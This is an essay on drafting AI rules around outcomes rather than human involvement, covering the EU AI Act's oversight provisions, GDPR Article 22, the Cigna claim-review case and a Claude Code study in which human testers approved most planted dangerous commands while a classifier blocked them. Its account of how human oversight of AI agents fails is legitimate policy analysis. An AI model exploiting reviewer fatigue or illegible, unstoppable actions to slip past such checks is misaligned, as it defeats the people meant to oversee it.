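# Writing AI rules around outcomes instead of assumed human involvement

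## Four kinds of rule and where human oversight fits among them

Many laws on artificial intelligence impose human-oversight duties, which require a person to monitor an AI system, approve its decisions, override them or be able to stop it. Lawmakers can also regulate the same system without mentioning a person, by setting a result that the organisation using it must reach and letting that organisation choose the method. Regulators of railways, buildings, cars and power plants have argued for decades over when to fix the method and when to fix the result. Anyone drafting rules for AI now faces the same choice, but newer systems complicate it because they carry out long series of actions while nobody directs the steps in between.

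Take a welfare office that uses an AI system to handle benefit claims. The system reads the application, asks for missing payslips, compares declared income with tax records, decides the claim and sends the letter. Lawmakers who worry about people wrongly losing support could write either of these rules:

- A trained officer must approve each refusal.
- Wrongful refusals must stay below a set rate.

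The approval rule is a design standard (many regulators say "prescriptive"), which specifies the method, device or procedure that the regulated organisation must use. The error-rate rule is a performance standard, which specifies a result and leaves the method open. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003) makes much the same distinction and traces the idea of requiring results as far back as the Code of Hammurabi, which required a builder to make the walls of a house solid.

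An office can comply with either rule while breaking the other. Suppose the system proposes 1,000 refusals a day and one officer has seven working hours to approve them, or about 25 seconds a file. If the officer signs them all unread, the office has fully complied with the approval rule, however many of the refusals are wrong. But it breaches the error-rate rule once wrongful refusals pass the threshold, and the officer's signatures are no defence. The office could also satisfy the error-rate rule with no officer at all, and some people will object to that however low the error rate is.

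### AI agents, and people in and on the loop

The system in the welfare office is an AI agent, meaning that it pursues a goal through many steps, using tools, with little human direction between steps. Published definitions share these features but differ in their details. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, stress that agents plan and adapt over long sequences of actions, whereas older systems produced one output per request. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* uses "agentic AI" as a separate term for several coordinated agents that divide a task and work on it over long periods.

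The important thing for a drafter is who chooses the steps. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) separates goal autonomy, which only the human user has, from solution autonomy, which the user grants to the agent. The welfare office sets the goal of deciding claims correctly. The agent then works out which records to pull and which software to call. It may hand part of the job to another AI, and it can act directly on the outside world, for instance by stopping a payment. Nobody at the office could have approved that sequence beforehand, because it hadn't been written down.

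A human in the loop approves each of the system's decisions before it takes effect, as the officer does under the approval rule. A human on the loop watches the system run and can intervene. In that role, the officer sees the day's decisions on a screen and can pause the agent, but the refusal letters go out unless the officer acts. If an officer in the loop is distracted or overloaded, a backlog builds up, but if the officer is on the loop, the letters keep going out with no visible sign of a problem.

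Mixed arrangements are common. The agent might settle plain cases and pass doubtful ones to a person. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, gives the example of a welfare system that should alert an officer when, say, income records conflict with the income a claimant declared. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) also warns against relying on such handovers, because a system can register high uncertainty and still proceed if its designers built no way to hand the case over. Some laws require human involvement only after the decision. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, software may make the first decision to remove a post, but "appropriately qualified staff" must take part in the later review, as an essay on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2025) notes.

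### The National Academies grid

Design and performance standards are only some of the kinds of rule. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering, give a fuller classification in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018). The federal pipeline safety regulator had asked them to compare "prescriptive" with "performance-based" safety rules, but their committee heard people use those labels so inconsistently that it sorted rules by two features instead.

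Two features of a rule combine to give four kinds. The first is whether the rule requires an action (a means) or requires that some outcome be reached or avoided (an end). The second is whether it targets one contributor to the problem (micro-level) or the problem as a whole (macro-level). American vehicle safety rules are mostly micro-level, with hundreds of separate standards that each address a single factor in crashes, such as lighting, braking or stability. The everyday examples below come from the chapter that sets out this classification, the National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*.

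| Kind of rule | Cell | Ordinary example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design standard | Micro-means | Install a particular type of valve | A trained officer approves each refusal of benefit |
| Performance standard | Micro-ends | Keep sulphur dioxide emissions below a certain level | Wrongful refusals of benefit stay below a set rate |
| Management-based rule | Macro-means | Establish and carry out a safety management programme | The developer of a high-risk AI system runs a quality management system |
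| General duty | Macro-ends | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards | Do not discriminate unlawfully against claimants, whoever or whatever makes the decision |

A management-based rule requires a firm to analyse its own risks, plan against them and check the plan. It does not prescribe a technique or a result. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) argue in *Management-Based Regulation* that it suits industries whose firms differ considerably and whose results are hard to monitor. Both conditions hold for much of AI. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, cites Coglianese and Crum for the view that the variety of AI uses favours this kind of rule, provided regulators have the capacity to keep scrutinising what firms do. The table's AI example is Article 17 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. A provider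 is a firm that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it.

A general duty is a broad command to avoid a harm, with penalties or liability once the harm occurs. The duty not to discriminate is an example. The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected of fraud, and argued in its defence that no human had decided to discriminate. Reed and colleagues recount that the Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument, holding that an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible. The duty still applied to the automated system because it contained no assumption about who or what would make the decision.

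Numerical performance standards are the hardest of the four to find in current AI law. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the technical standards that accompany the AI Act set out ways to measure accuracy but do not say how accurate a system must be before it can be sold. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration's AI guidance also sets no fixed pass mark and treats test results as evidence for a particular claim in a particular context. The error-rate rule for the welfare office is therefore more a proposal than a description of what legislatures now do.

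The boundaries between the table's cells are also less clear than they look. The committee classes American fuel economy rules as macro-level because the regulator sets a fleetwide average and leaves weight, engine size and aerodynamics to the carmaker. Yet those rules set a number that the carmaker must hit, much like an emissions limit, and have little in common with a vague duty to keep a workplace safe. The distinction between means and ends is clearer, and it is the more important one for human oversight.

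### Why "performance-based" misleads

The phrase "performance-based regulation" is common in this field but does not always refer to performance standards. Some regulators do use it that way, including the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose *Performance-based regulation* defines it as a focus on measurable outcomes without direction on how to obtain them. However, the pipeline regulator that commissioned the National Academies study had long applied the phrase to its integrity management rules, which require operators to run a programme for finding and controlling threats to their pipes but set no limit on how often pipes may fail. The American offshore drilling regulator also applied it to the safety management rules it inherited after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout. When the National Academies committee mapped common labels onto its grid, it put "performance-based" in two different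 cells.

According to the committee, both kinds of rule leave firms some freedom, and people mistook that freedom for the defining feature. But a management-based rule is quite prescriptive about management. A firm cannot replace the required risk analysis with another activity it thinks would work better.

The two differ when an organisation takes every step the rule requires and the harm continues. The organisation has then broken a performance standard, whereas under a management-based rule it has complied, though it may have to revise its plan. A company could develop an agent under a thorough, fully documented quality management system and sell it to the welfare office, and the agent could still refuse one deserving claimant in five. Those refusals alone would not put anyone in breach of Article 17. A drafter who wants the refusal rate itself to have legal consequences has to write the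 rate into the rule.

Some of the people who briefed the committee made the opposite mistake, calling a rule "prescriptive" when it set only a result, because only one technology could achieve that result. They had a point. In *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a talk on the study, Coglianese (2019) told the pipeline regulator's advisers that a rule about ends gives no more flexibility than a rule about means if there is currently only one way to comply. If the welfare office can keep wrongful refusals under the threshold only by having an officer read every file, the error-rate rule and the approval rule require the same thing for now. Once a better method became available, only the error-rate rule would let the office adopt it without waiting for the legislature.

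### Loose and tight, near and far

Performance standards vary widely in how specific they are. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead illustrate this with plants growing beside railway track. A loose standard requires the railway to control vegetation so that it does not become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility. A tight one requires the railway to keep vegetation at least three feet from the track. The American regulation, reproduced in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 49. Transportation § 49.213.37 Vegetation*, is loose. Plants must not endanger track-carrying structures by fire, hide signs and signals, interfere with employees' normal trackside duties or stop signal lines from working.

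The loose version relies more on the judgement of the railway and the inspector, who may disagree about what counts as a hazard. Anyone with a tape measure can check the tight version, but the measurement is an imperfect proxy for the hazard, since a tall bush four feet from the rails can still hide a signal. For the welfare office, a loose rule would be "refusals must be well founded". A tight rule would be "no more than two refusals in every hundred may prove wrong when an independent officer re-examines a random monthly sample", and someone would have to justify both the two-in-a-hundred limit and the monthly sampling.

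Standards also differ in how closely they target the harm that prompted them. A rule against injuries from plane crashes states the final goal and leaves airlines wide discretion. A rule that aircraft must have enough engine power to climb quickly to cruising altitude covers one step toward that goal and leaves much less discretion. In the welfare case, the final harm is hardship among people entitled to help. A wrongful refusal is one step removed from that harm, and the agent's score on a set of test cases before launch is further removed. The test score also only predicts what will happen, whereas re-examining refusals measures what did. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead draw the same distinction between computer simulations of nuclear plants and continuous monitors on smokestacks.

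Another difference relevant to oversight is that the approval rule applies to each refusal, while the error-rate rule applies to refusals as a group and deliberately allows some to be wrong. The office's compliance with the error-rate rule does not help a claimant whose wrongful refusal falls within the permitted two per cent.

### Where human-oversight duties fall

Most human-oversight duties prescribe a means. The approval rule plainly does, as does the Digital Services Act when it requires qualified staff. So does Article 26(2) of the AI Act, which requires deployers (the organisations that use a high-risk system) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An inspector can check duties like these from staff lists and training records. Reed and colleagues observe that most of the AI Act's duties on organisations using AI are duties of care, under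 which the organisation guarantees that monitoring exists but not that harm will be avoided. They add that following the required processes makes AI safer only to the extent that the legislature correctly predicted which processes would prevent the harm.

Some duties are worded more like required results. Article 14, the AI Act's central oversight provision, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a functional and relatively non-prescriptive standard. (The Act's high-risk duties were postponed and now start to apply in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.) On the grid, Article 14 is probably best classed as a loose performance standard for a design feature. It seems to set an end, but that end is that oversight be possible, which is some way removed from the decision a claimant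 receives. It also defines no threshold for "effectively".

How much the word "effectively" could require depends on its definition. In a document that disclaims any legal interpretation, the EDPS sets a demanding standard under which oversight is effective when the person's involvement has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm or making decisions fairer. If a court or regulator adopted that reading, the welfare office would need to show that its refusals are better with the officer than without, and the oversight duty would become close to the error-rate rule. If effectiveness means only that a competent person has a screen and a stop button, the duty remains a design standard, though worded in terms of results. EDPS (2026), a later checklist, says that effectiveness depends significantly on how organisations design and implement oversight in practice, so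 an officer's presence alone does little to show that oversight is effective.

Every design standard contains a prediction that the required method will produce the desired result. Engineers can test how a valve will behave under pressure once for thousands of identical valves. An oversight duty, however, relies on a person to notice a bad refusal, understand why it is bad and act before the letter goes out. The prediction that the person will do this is the rule's human assumption. If an agent decides claims faster than anyone can read them, that assumption may become false while the office still complies with the rule. A performance standard avoids that particular prediction, but it needs a result that someone can define, measure and enforce.

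The National Academies committee found that regulators in each country it studied combined several kinds of rule for the same industry. A legislature could likewise require both a human officer and a maximum error rate. For each oversight clause, the drafter still has to decide when a required result should replace the required person.

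## Finding what a rule assumes people will do

Before replacing a required person with a required result, a drafter needs to know what the person was there to do, and oversight clauses seldom state it. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, observe that even policymakers who deliberately put a person into an automated process rarely set out what that person should achieve. A reader usually has to work it out from the wording. Four steps are enough for most clauses:

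1. Mark each word that presupposes a person. Nouns such as "officer" and "natural person" are easy to spot. Verbs such as "understand", "consider" and "be satisfied that" are easier to miss.
2. Name what the person should supply, for example a correction, a reason or a delay.
3. List the conditions for supplying it. The person needs information, time, skill, authority and a step in the process at which to act.
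4. Ask what breaks if the person is absent, then ask again supposing that the person is present but idle.

Absence and idleness can have very different effects. Under the welfare office's approval rule, a backlog soon shows that the officer is away, but nothing shows that the officer is signing files without reading them. A clause is worrying if the organisation still complies with it when an idle person has removed the protection.

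### Nine things a person might supply

For the second step, Crootof and colleagues list nine roles. They call the list illustrative, and one person often fills several roles at once.

| Role | What the person supplies | The officer in the welfare office |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Better decisions, by catching mistakes, allowing for unusual circumstances or countering bias | Sees that the agent counted a one-off insurance payout as income |
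| Resilience | A fallback or emergency stop when the system fails | Pauses the agent after a faulty update |
| Justificatory | Reasons that the affected person can accept or contest | Explains the refusal by reference to the claimant's own file |
| Dignitary | Respect for the affected person as a person | Hears the claimant before refusing |
| Accountability | Someone to bear legal or moral responsibility | Answers for the refusal by name |
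| Stand-in | Visible proof that somebody did something about automation | Appears in the office's published AI policy |
| Friction | Delay | Limits refusals to the number one person can sign |
| "Warm body" | A job that survives automation | Keeps a post the agent could make redundant |
| Interface | A link between the system and its users | Enters the claimant's story and passes on the result |

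These roles call for different powers. According to Crootof and colleagues, someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who gives reasons must understand the machine's decision but need not be able to change it. A person whose only role is to absorb blame needs neither. Legal scholars call such a person a "liability sponge", or a "moral crumple zone" when the blame would otherwise reach the technology and the people who designed or bought it.

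The roles also differ in whether an idle officer can still fill them. An officer who signs decisions without reading them doesn't correct or explain anything, but still slows the office to the speed at which one person can sign, and still has a job. The approval rule therefore still works if the legislature wanted delay, but not if it wanted fewer wrongful refusals.

Michigan's unemployment agency shows why it matters whether human reviewers correct a system's errors. Its automated system accused people of fraud and began taking their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93 per cent of those accusations wrong, compared with 44 per cent where a person had reviewed the case. If the two groups of cases were comparable, reviewers removed about half of the errors. The state settled a lawsuit by promising to involve a person in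 every fraud determination, but the promise set no limit on the errors that remain after review.

A stated role can also hide another one. Professionals who want to keep their jobs have an obvious reason to say they are there to correct errors, and Crootof and colleagues point out that this narrows the debate. If errors are the real concern, lawmakers could instead require the system to perform better, though some jobs would be lost. Once a legislature admits it wants to preserve the jobs, people can debate whether doing so is worth the tradeoffs.

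### Conditions the person depends on

A rule may name a role without providing the information or authority that the role requires. Even a small design detail can keep people from getting the information they need. Before the collision of the American destroyer USS John S. McCain, a display showed which station was steering the ship, but the type was so small that neither helmsman noticed it was the wrong one. People may also have formal authority but face penalties for using it. Many American states require doctors to consult a scoring algorithm before prescribing controlled drugs, and the company behind it insists that the doctor decides. But a doctor who overrules a high-risk score risks prosecution for overprescribing, so Crootof and colleagues expect that doctors will rarely correct the algorithm.

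AI agents make the last condition, a step at which to act, especially hard to meet. Suppose the welfare agent stops a payment halfway through its work and drafts the refusal letter at the end. An officer who approves letters has the information, skill and authority to act, and perhaps enough time, but sees the case only after the claimant has lost the money.

American railway regulations, as Crootof and colleagues describe them, require companies to document their assumptions about human performance so that someone can later check whether those assumptions were accurate. An AI rule could require the same of whoever designs the oversight.

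### Article 14, clause by clause

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the AI Act's oversight provision as it stood on 27 July 2026. The first of its five paragraphs requires providers to build systems that people can "effectively" oversee. Although this paragraph mentions people, it requires only that oversight be possible. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of penalties for failed oversight, stresses that Article 14 requires that a human be able to override the system, but not that anyone be present. If the welfare office never assigns an overseer, the provider who sold it a system with good controls has not breached paragraph 1.

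Paragraph 2 comes closest to naming a role, since it requires oversight to aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Crootof and colleagues, working from the 2021 draft of the Act, read this aim as a mixture of corrective and dignitary goals. An officer could serve one and neglect the other, for instance by making refusals more accurate without ever hearing a claimant, and paragraph 2 provides no way to rank them.

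The detailed assumptions are in paragraph 4, which requires the provider to enable overseers to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. The 2021 draft required them to "fully understand" the system, whereas the final text has "properly understand", so legislators have already lowered the expectation once. The clause still assumes that the provider knows the limitations and that an anomaly looks different from ordinary work. If a system scores each claim, an officer can compare this week's scores with last month's. The officer has no such baseline for an agent that searches the records differently for each claim, unless the provider builds one.

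Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. This requirement is unusual for a law because it concerns a person's state of mind. Inspectors cannot see that awareness, and whether it changes behaviour is an empirical question. An officer could complete a course on automation bias, remember all of it and still sign refusals without reading them. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* describes this as the kind of failure the clause anticipates but cannot prevent.

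The override clause covers the power to disregard or reverse the system's output "in any particular situation". This power serves the corrective role and, in unusual cases, allows the officer to make an exception. The word "output" assumes a distinct product that the officer sees and can undo. A score on a screen fits that assumption well, but a stopped payment fits it less well because the office can restore the money but not the tenancy the claimant lost while the payment was stopped.

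The stop button is there for resilience. The clause requires a button "or a similar procedure" that halts the system in a safe state, so it works only if somebody notices trouble, reaches the control in time and has a safe state available. In the welfare office, pressing stop at eleven in the morning might leave the computer in a safe state but several hundred claimants with their payments cut and no letter explaining why. A provider that took the clause seriously would need to define "safe" for the people affected, for example by having the agent restore any payment whose case it had not finished.

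Paragraph 5, on remote biometric identification, instead bars a deployer from acting on a match, such as a face picked out of a crowd, until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The process stops if either person is absent, but two people who confirm the match without checking it still satisfy the wording. The second check also adds protection only if the two people make different mistakes. If each wrongly confirms one in five false matches, and their errors are independent, both will confirm only one in 25. If the same blurred photographs mislead them both, they will still confirm one in five. The word "separately" suggests that the checks should be independent but does not clearly bar the second person from seeing the first one's answer.

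The two-person check also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Preventing false arrests is one of the main reasons to have a person check facial recognition results, and Crootof and colleagues note that such systems have made more errors for Black women than for white men. A drafter who applied the fourth step to this exception would ask what replaces the second checker in the corrective role, and paragraph 5 names no replacement.

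### Whether agents can be legible and stoppable

Schwemer and Koivisto, in Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), object that Article 14 assumes people with "almost superhuman capacities" who monitor, detect, interpret, intervene and decide when to stop. Gardhouse and colleagues focus on the system instead, arguing that paragraph 4 assumes overseers can follow its relevant behaviour in real time and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible.

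They doubt both for agents. Agents can work at superhuman speed and scale, sometimes through further agents, and people have a limited understanding of how agents reach decisions. An emergency shutdown tied to certain events works only if somebody can specify those events in advance, which is often impossible for a system operating in novel situations. Returning to an earlier state requires a safe earlier state, and some actions are irreversible. The firm selling the agent may also lack the necessary information, because it often builds on another company's general-purpose model, and the Act doesn't require that company to disclose enough for close oversight.

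Defenders of Article 14 can reply that it specifies the function of oversight but leaves the method open. Paragraph 3 requires measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", and the abilities in paragraph 4 apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025), written before the Act's adoption, traces this flexibility to the Commission's expert group on AI. The group treated oversight as one safeguard among several and thought intensive testing could make up for weaker oversight. The Commission's later white paper even counted built-in operating limits, such as one at which the system hands the decision to a person, as human oversight.

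On this view, nobody has to watch every step. The provider of the welfare agent could withhold its power to stop payments, delay each refusal for a day and attach a one-page summary of the evidence. An officer could then follow what the agent was doing and stop it before any harm occurred. To that extent, the provider can choose to make the agent easy to follow and stop, but doing so makes it somewhat slower. Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge this tradeoff when they note that effective oversight can undermine the reason for using an agent.

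But proportionality does not exempt an agent from oversight. If measures must match the level of autonomy, a more autonomous system presumably needs more of them. Griesel and Matschak add that the room for lighter measures is limited because the rule covers only systems already classed as high-risk. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" also qualifies only the list of abilities in paragraph 4, not the basic requirement in paragraph 1 that people can effectively oversee the system.

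If no design could let people oversee a particular agent, the natural conclusion is that its provider may not market it for a high-risk use. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reaches that conclusion for high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace, saying that they cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. In that case, the false assumption that people can oversee the agent keeps it off the market rather than leaving the rule without effect.

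This defence of Article 14 seems right as a reading of the text, but it depends on somebody testing whether oversight is possible. Nannini and colleagues report that, as of early 2026, the European standard on human oversight was still a working draft and the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents. Until there is a test for "effectively", a provider can add a dashboard and a stop button to an agent whose actions nobody can follow and still make a respectable case for compliance. Gardhouse and colleagues are therefore more persuasive about how Article 14 will work in practice than about what it requires.

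### What deployers must do, and from when

Article 14 governs what the provider builds. Staffing falls to the deployer under a separate provision. The European Commission's *Article 26* contains four relevant duties and freedoms:

- Deployers must take measures to ensure that they use the system according to its instructions (paragraph 1).
- They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (paragraph 2).
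- They remain free to organise their own resources when implementing the oversight measures indicated by the provider (paragraph 3).
- They must monitor the system on the basis of the instructions, and suspend its use if they have reason to consider that it may present a risk as the Act defines it (paragraph 5).

Of the conditions in the third step, paragraph 2 covers skill and authority but does not mention time or a point at which to intervene. An office that gives one well-trained officer 1,000 refusals a day could argue that it complies, and a regulator who disagreed would have to rely heavily on the words "necessary support". The duty is to assign the task, so the office is in breach if it assigns no one but may not be if the officer it assigns does nothing. An article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that compliance teams tend to point to an organisational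 chart and assume that it is enough.

Gardhouse and colleagues go further and argue that deployers need not carry out the oversight measures at all. They say the general duty to follow instructions does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight, and that the monitoring duty requires only passive observation and suspension. They probably overstate the gap. Paragraph 3 refers to the deployer "implementing" the provider's measures and leaves open only how to resource them. Article 13 of the Act also requires the instructions for use to describe those measures, so an office that ignored them would struggle to show that it had used the system as instructed.

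They are right that the duty is indirect. What the office must do depends on a manual written by another firm, and if the manual recommends "appropriate supervision", the office has to do very little. A drafter who wants deployers to do something specific, such as reading the evidence before each refusal, should put it in the rule.

Paragraph 2 is still an improvement on the 2021 draft, which placed no direct oversight duty on the organisation using the system. Crootof and colleagues complained then that nobody was responsible for the person and the machine as a single working system, and the final Act's division of duties between provider and deployer only partly fixes this. In *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, Kaminski and Selbst argue that duties are divided this way because the Act is built on product safety law and treats AI systems as products, not as bureaucratic processes. But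 a decision to refuse someone benefits comes from a bureaucratic process, in which workload and office politics matter as much as the software.

The officer may be the person most exposed by this arrangement. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), which classifies the ways such set-ups fail, finds that the failures are often outside the human's control and warns against legal frameworks that make the human a scapegoat. An officer named under paragraph 2, with 25 seconds a file, could easily become one.

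The postponement of these duties comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which sets these dates:

| System | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
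| Systems already on the market or in service before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly after that date |
| Systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | Compliance by 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A welfare office that started using its agent in mid-2027 and did not change its design would therefore not have to meet Articles 14 and 26 until August 2030. The exemption for older systems is harder to apply to agents, since their behaviour can change through use even if nobody alters the design.

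The Omnibus also weakened a duty relevant to the overseer's skill. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, and now they have to take measures to support the development of that understanding. However, under the Omnibus the Commission is to issue guidelines on Article 26, among other provisions, and these could still specify what "necessary support" means.

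### When a person's involvement decides whether the rule applies

The AI Act puts a person into a process, and data protection law also uses human involvement to determine when a rule applies. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law come with safeguards such as the chance to obtain human intervention. Verfassungsblog notes that it remains unclear whether a person's mere presence makes that intervention legitimate or whether the person must have some actual power to correct the decision.

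The word "solely" in Article 22 is about human involvement, although it doesn't mention people. Adding a person to the process can take a decision outside the article, but whether it does depends on how much that person must do. The UK and California specify this more fully in their rules.

| Law | When a decision counts as automated | What the text requires of the person |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | It is based "solely" on automated processing | Nothing specific |
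| UK GDPR, Article 22A, inserted by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | There is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it | No list of conditions, but anyone assessing the involvement must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling |
| California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology, adopted in 2025 | The business uses the technology's output to decide without human involvement | Know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision |

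If a bank clerk signs loan refusals without reading them, the bank can argue from the wording of GDPR Article 22 that the decisions were not solely automated. EU data protection authorities reject token involvement in their guidance, and in the 2023 SCHUFA case the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The protection against a clerk who doesn't read the refusals therefore comes from outside the article. In the UK the clerk's involvement would probably not count as "meaningful", and in California it would fail the requirement to review and analyse.

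In both Britain and California, a bank can't avoid the rules on automated decisions by employing a clerk who doesn't really review them, whereas the welfare office faces no consequence under its approval rule if its officer does the same. This is an advance in drafting, though being subject to the rules has only modest consequences. The same British Act relaxed the general restriction on automated decisions, keeping it mainly for those that use sensitive data such as health records and allowing most others with safeguards. California's regulations cover businesses, not public bodies, and focus on notice, access and opting out.

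California's wording also comes close to the list of conditions in the third step, since it includes skill, information and authority. It doesn't mention time, although a clerk with 25 seconds per file could hardly meet its requirement to analyse the output. It also doesn't mention a step at which the reviewer can act. The text describes a reviewer who receives an output and then uses it to decide, but an agent may freeze an account several steps before any reviewer sees the case.

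If a rule's scope depends on human involvement, organisations can also change their staffing to fall inside or outside it as suits them. Article 22 gives them a reason to add a person, but Crootof and colleagues give examples of organisations keeping people out. The US National Security Agency reportedly minimised human review of surveillance material on the reasoning that sorting by machine alone would not count as a constitutional "search". YouTube reportedly automates copyright takedowns partly because a human reviewer would trigger a costlier legal analysis of fair use. Drafters can remove both incentives by defining a rule's scope by the decision's effect on the person concerned. Article 22 already contains such a test in its reference to legal or similarly significant effects, and the result of that test does not depend on how many people take part in the decision.

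## Checking whether the overseer still does the job

An organisation can appoint a trained overseer with full authority to step in and still get no benefit. The work may arrive faster than anyone can read it, or the screen may omit a fact that would have changed the decision. The overseer may also have stopped checking because the system is nearly always right. Staff lists and training records won't show these problems, so an inspector has to look at what overseers do with each case.

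### How many seconds each case gets

Time is the easiest condition to check because it only takes division. Suppose the welfare office's agent now takes 50,000 actions a day, counting every record it opens, message it sends and payment it changes. A person who needs two minutes per action can review 210 in a seven-hour day, so full review would take 239 people. If the office has five reviewers, they have about 2.5 seconds for each action.

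Two minutes may well be too short. The American health insurer Cigna gave its doctors about four minutes to decide a prior authorisation, a request to approve a treatment before the patient receives it. Some complained that they couldn't do the job well in that time, according to reporting republished by PNHP, a doctors' group. At four minutes per action, the welfare office would need 477 reviewers.

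The office could sensibly stop reviewing every action. Five people spending two minutes on each action can review 1,050 a day, about 2 per cent of the total, and their work may be very valuable if they focus on payment cuts and doubtful refusals. But if a rule requires a person to approve every action, choosing the right ones to review doesn't count towards compliance, and the easiest way to comply is to have the five people click "approve" 50,000 times a day.

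Many American states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's software, called PxDx, compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of diagnoses for which the company considered the test or treatment necessary. Doctors then signed off the mismatches in batches, and a former Cigna doctor said that 50 took about ten seconds. A former official who helped conceive the system said the team had thought it might fall into a legal grey zone, but the company's lawyers had approved it.

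Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said that PxDx covered only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that the software automatically paid 94 per cent of the claims it checked, and that nobody was denied care because the review took place after treatment. Doctors could resubmit a refused claim with a corrected code, or appeal. Cigna also said that the tool was simple sorting technology and involved no AI. According to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, the company said that unmatched claims went to a physician for individual review, no more than 50 at a time.

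Most of this reply is about how much harm a wrong refusal could do, and it is partly convincing on that point. But the 94 per cent are claims that no doctor needed to see, so the figure can't be used to judge how carefully doctors examined the rest, and Cigna's statement didn't address the 1.2 seconds. A class action in California over the system is still undecided. Hilton's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the judge gave Cigna a partial win but left room for the case to continue. The trial is scheduled for November 2027, according to the schedule both sides cite in *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

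Fast signatures hide the software's errors, although they do no damage when the software is right. One patient, himself a physician, appealed a refusal to pay $350 for a vitamin D test that had found a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but an independent reviewer who read the medical record overturned it seven months after the test. Cigna had estimated in an internal document that only 5 per cent of people would appeal a PxDx refusal, so a regulator who counted successful appeals would have seen very few of the errors.

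### What reviewers catch when they do look

PxDx was a simple matching tool. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, it normally asked the user for permission first. Anthropic then switched most individual and team users to "auto mode", in which a separate AI classifier checks each action instead. To support that change, the company tested how well people checked the agent's actions.

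Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Nothing dangerous could run, whatever the tester answered. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. They refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent). The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

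The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused only six that the classifier let through. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, so adding a person would have improved the result by about half a percentage point. Under the EDPS's demanding reading of "effective" oversight, a person's involvement must make outcomes better, and here it would barely have done so.

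Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop could come from differences between testers, since people who click quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner. But it is also what one would expect from approval fatigue, in which people who must approve one request after another stop paying attention to them.

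Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and a developer whose own files are at risk might check more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were chosen to be obviously dangerous. The 13.6 per cent figure probably doesn't apply to a welfare office. Still, most of the professionals approved a command they should have refused, and the study's limitations don't easily explain that.

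Data from ordinary use suggest the same thing, though less clearly. Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent. By June 2026, about half of command-line users had given the agent standing permission for some commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off.

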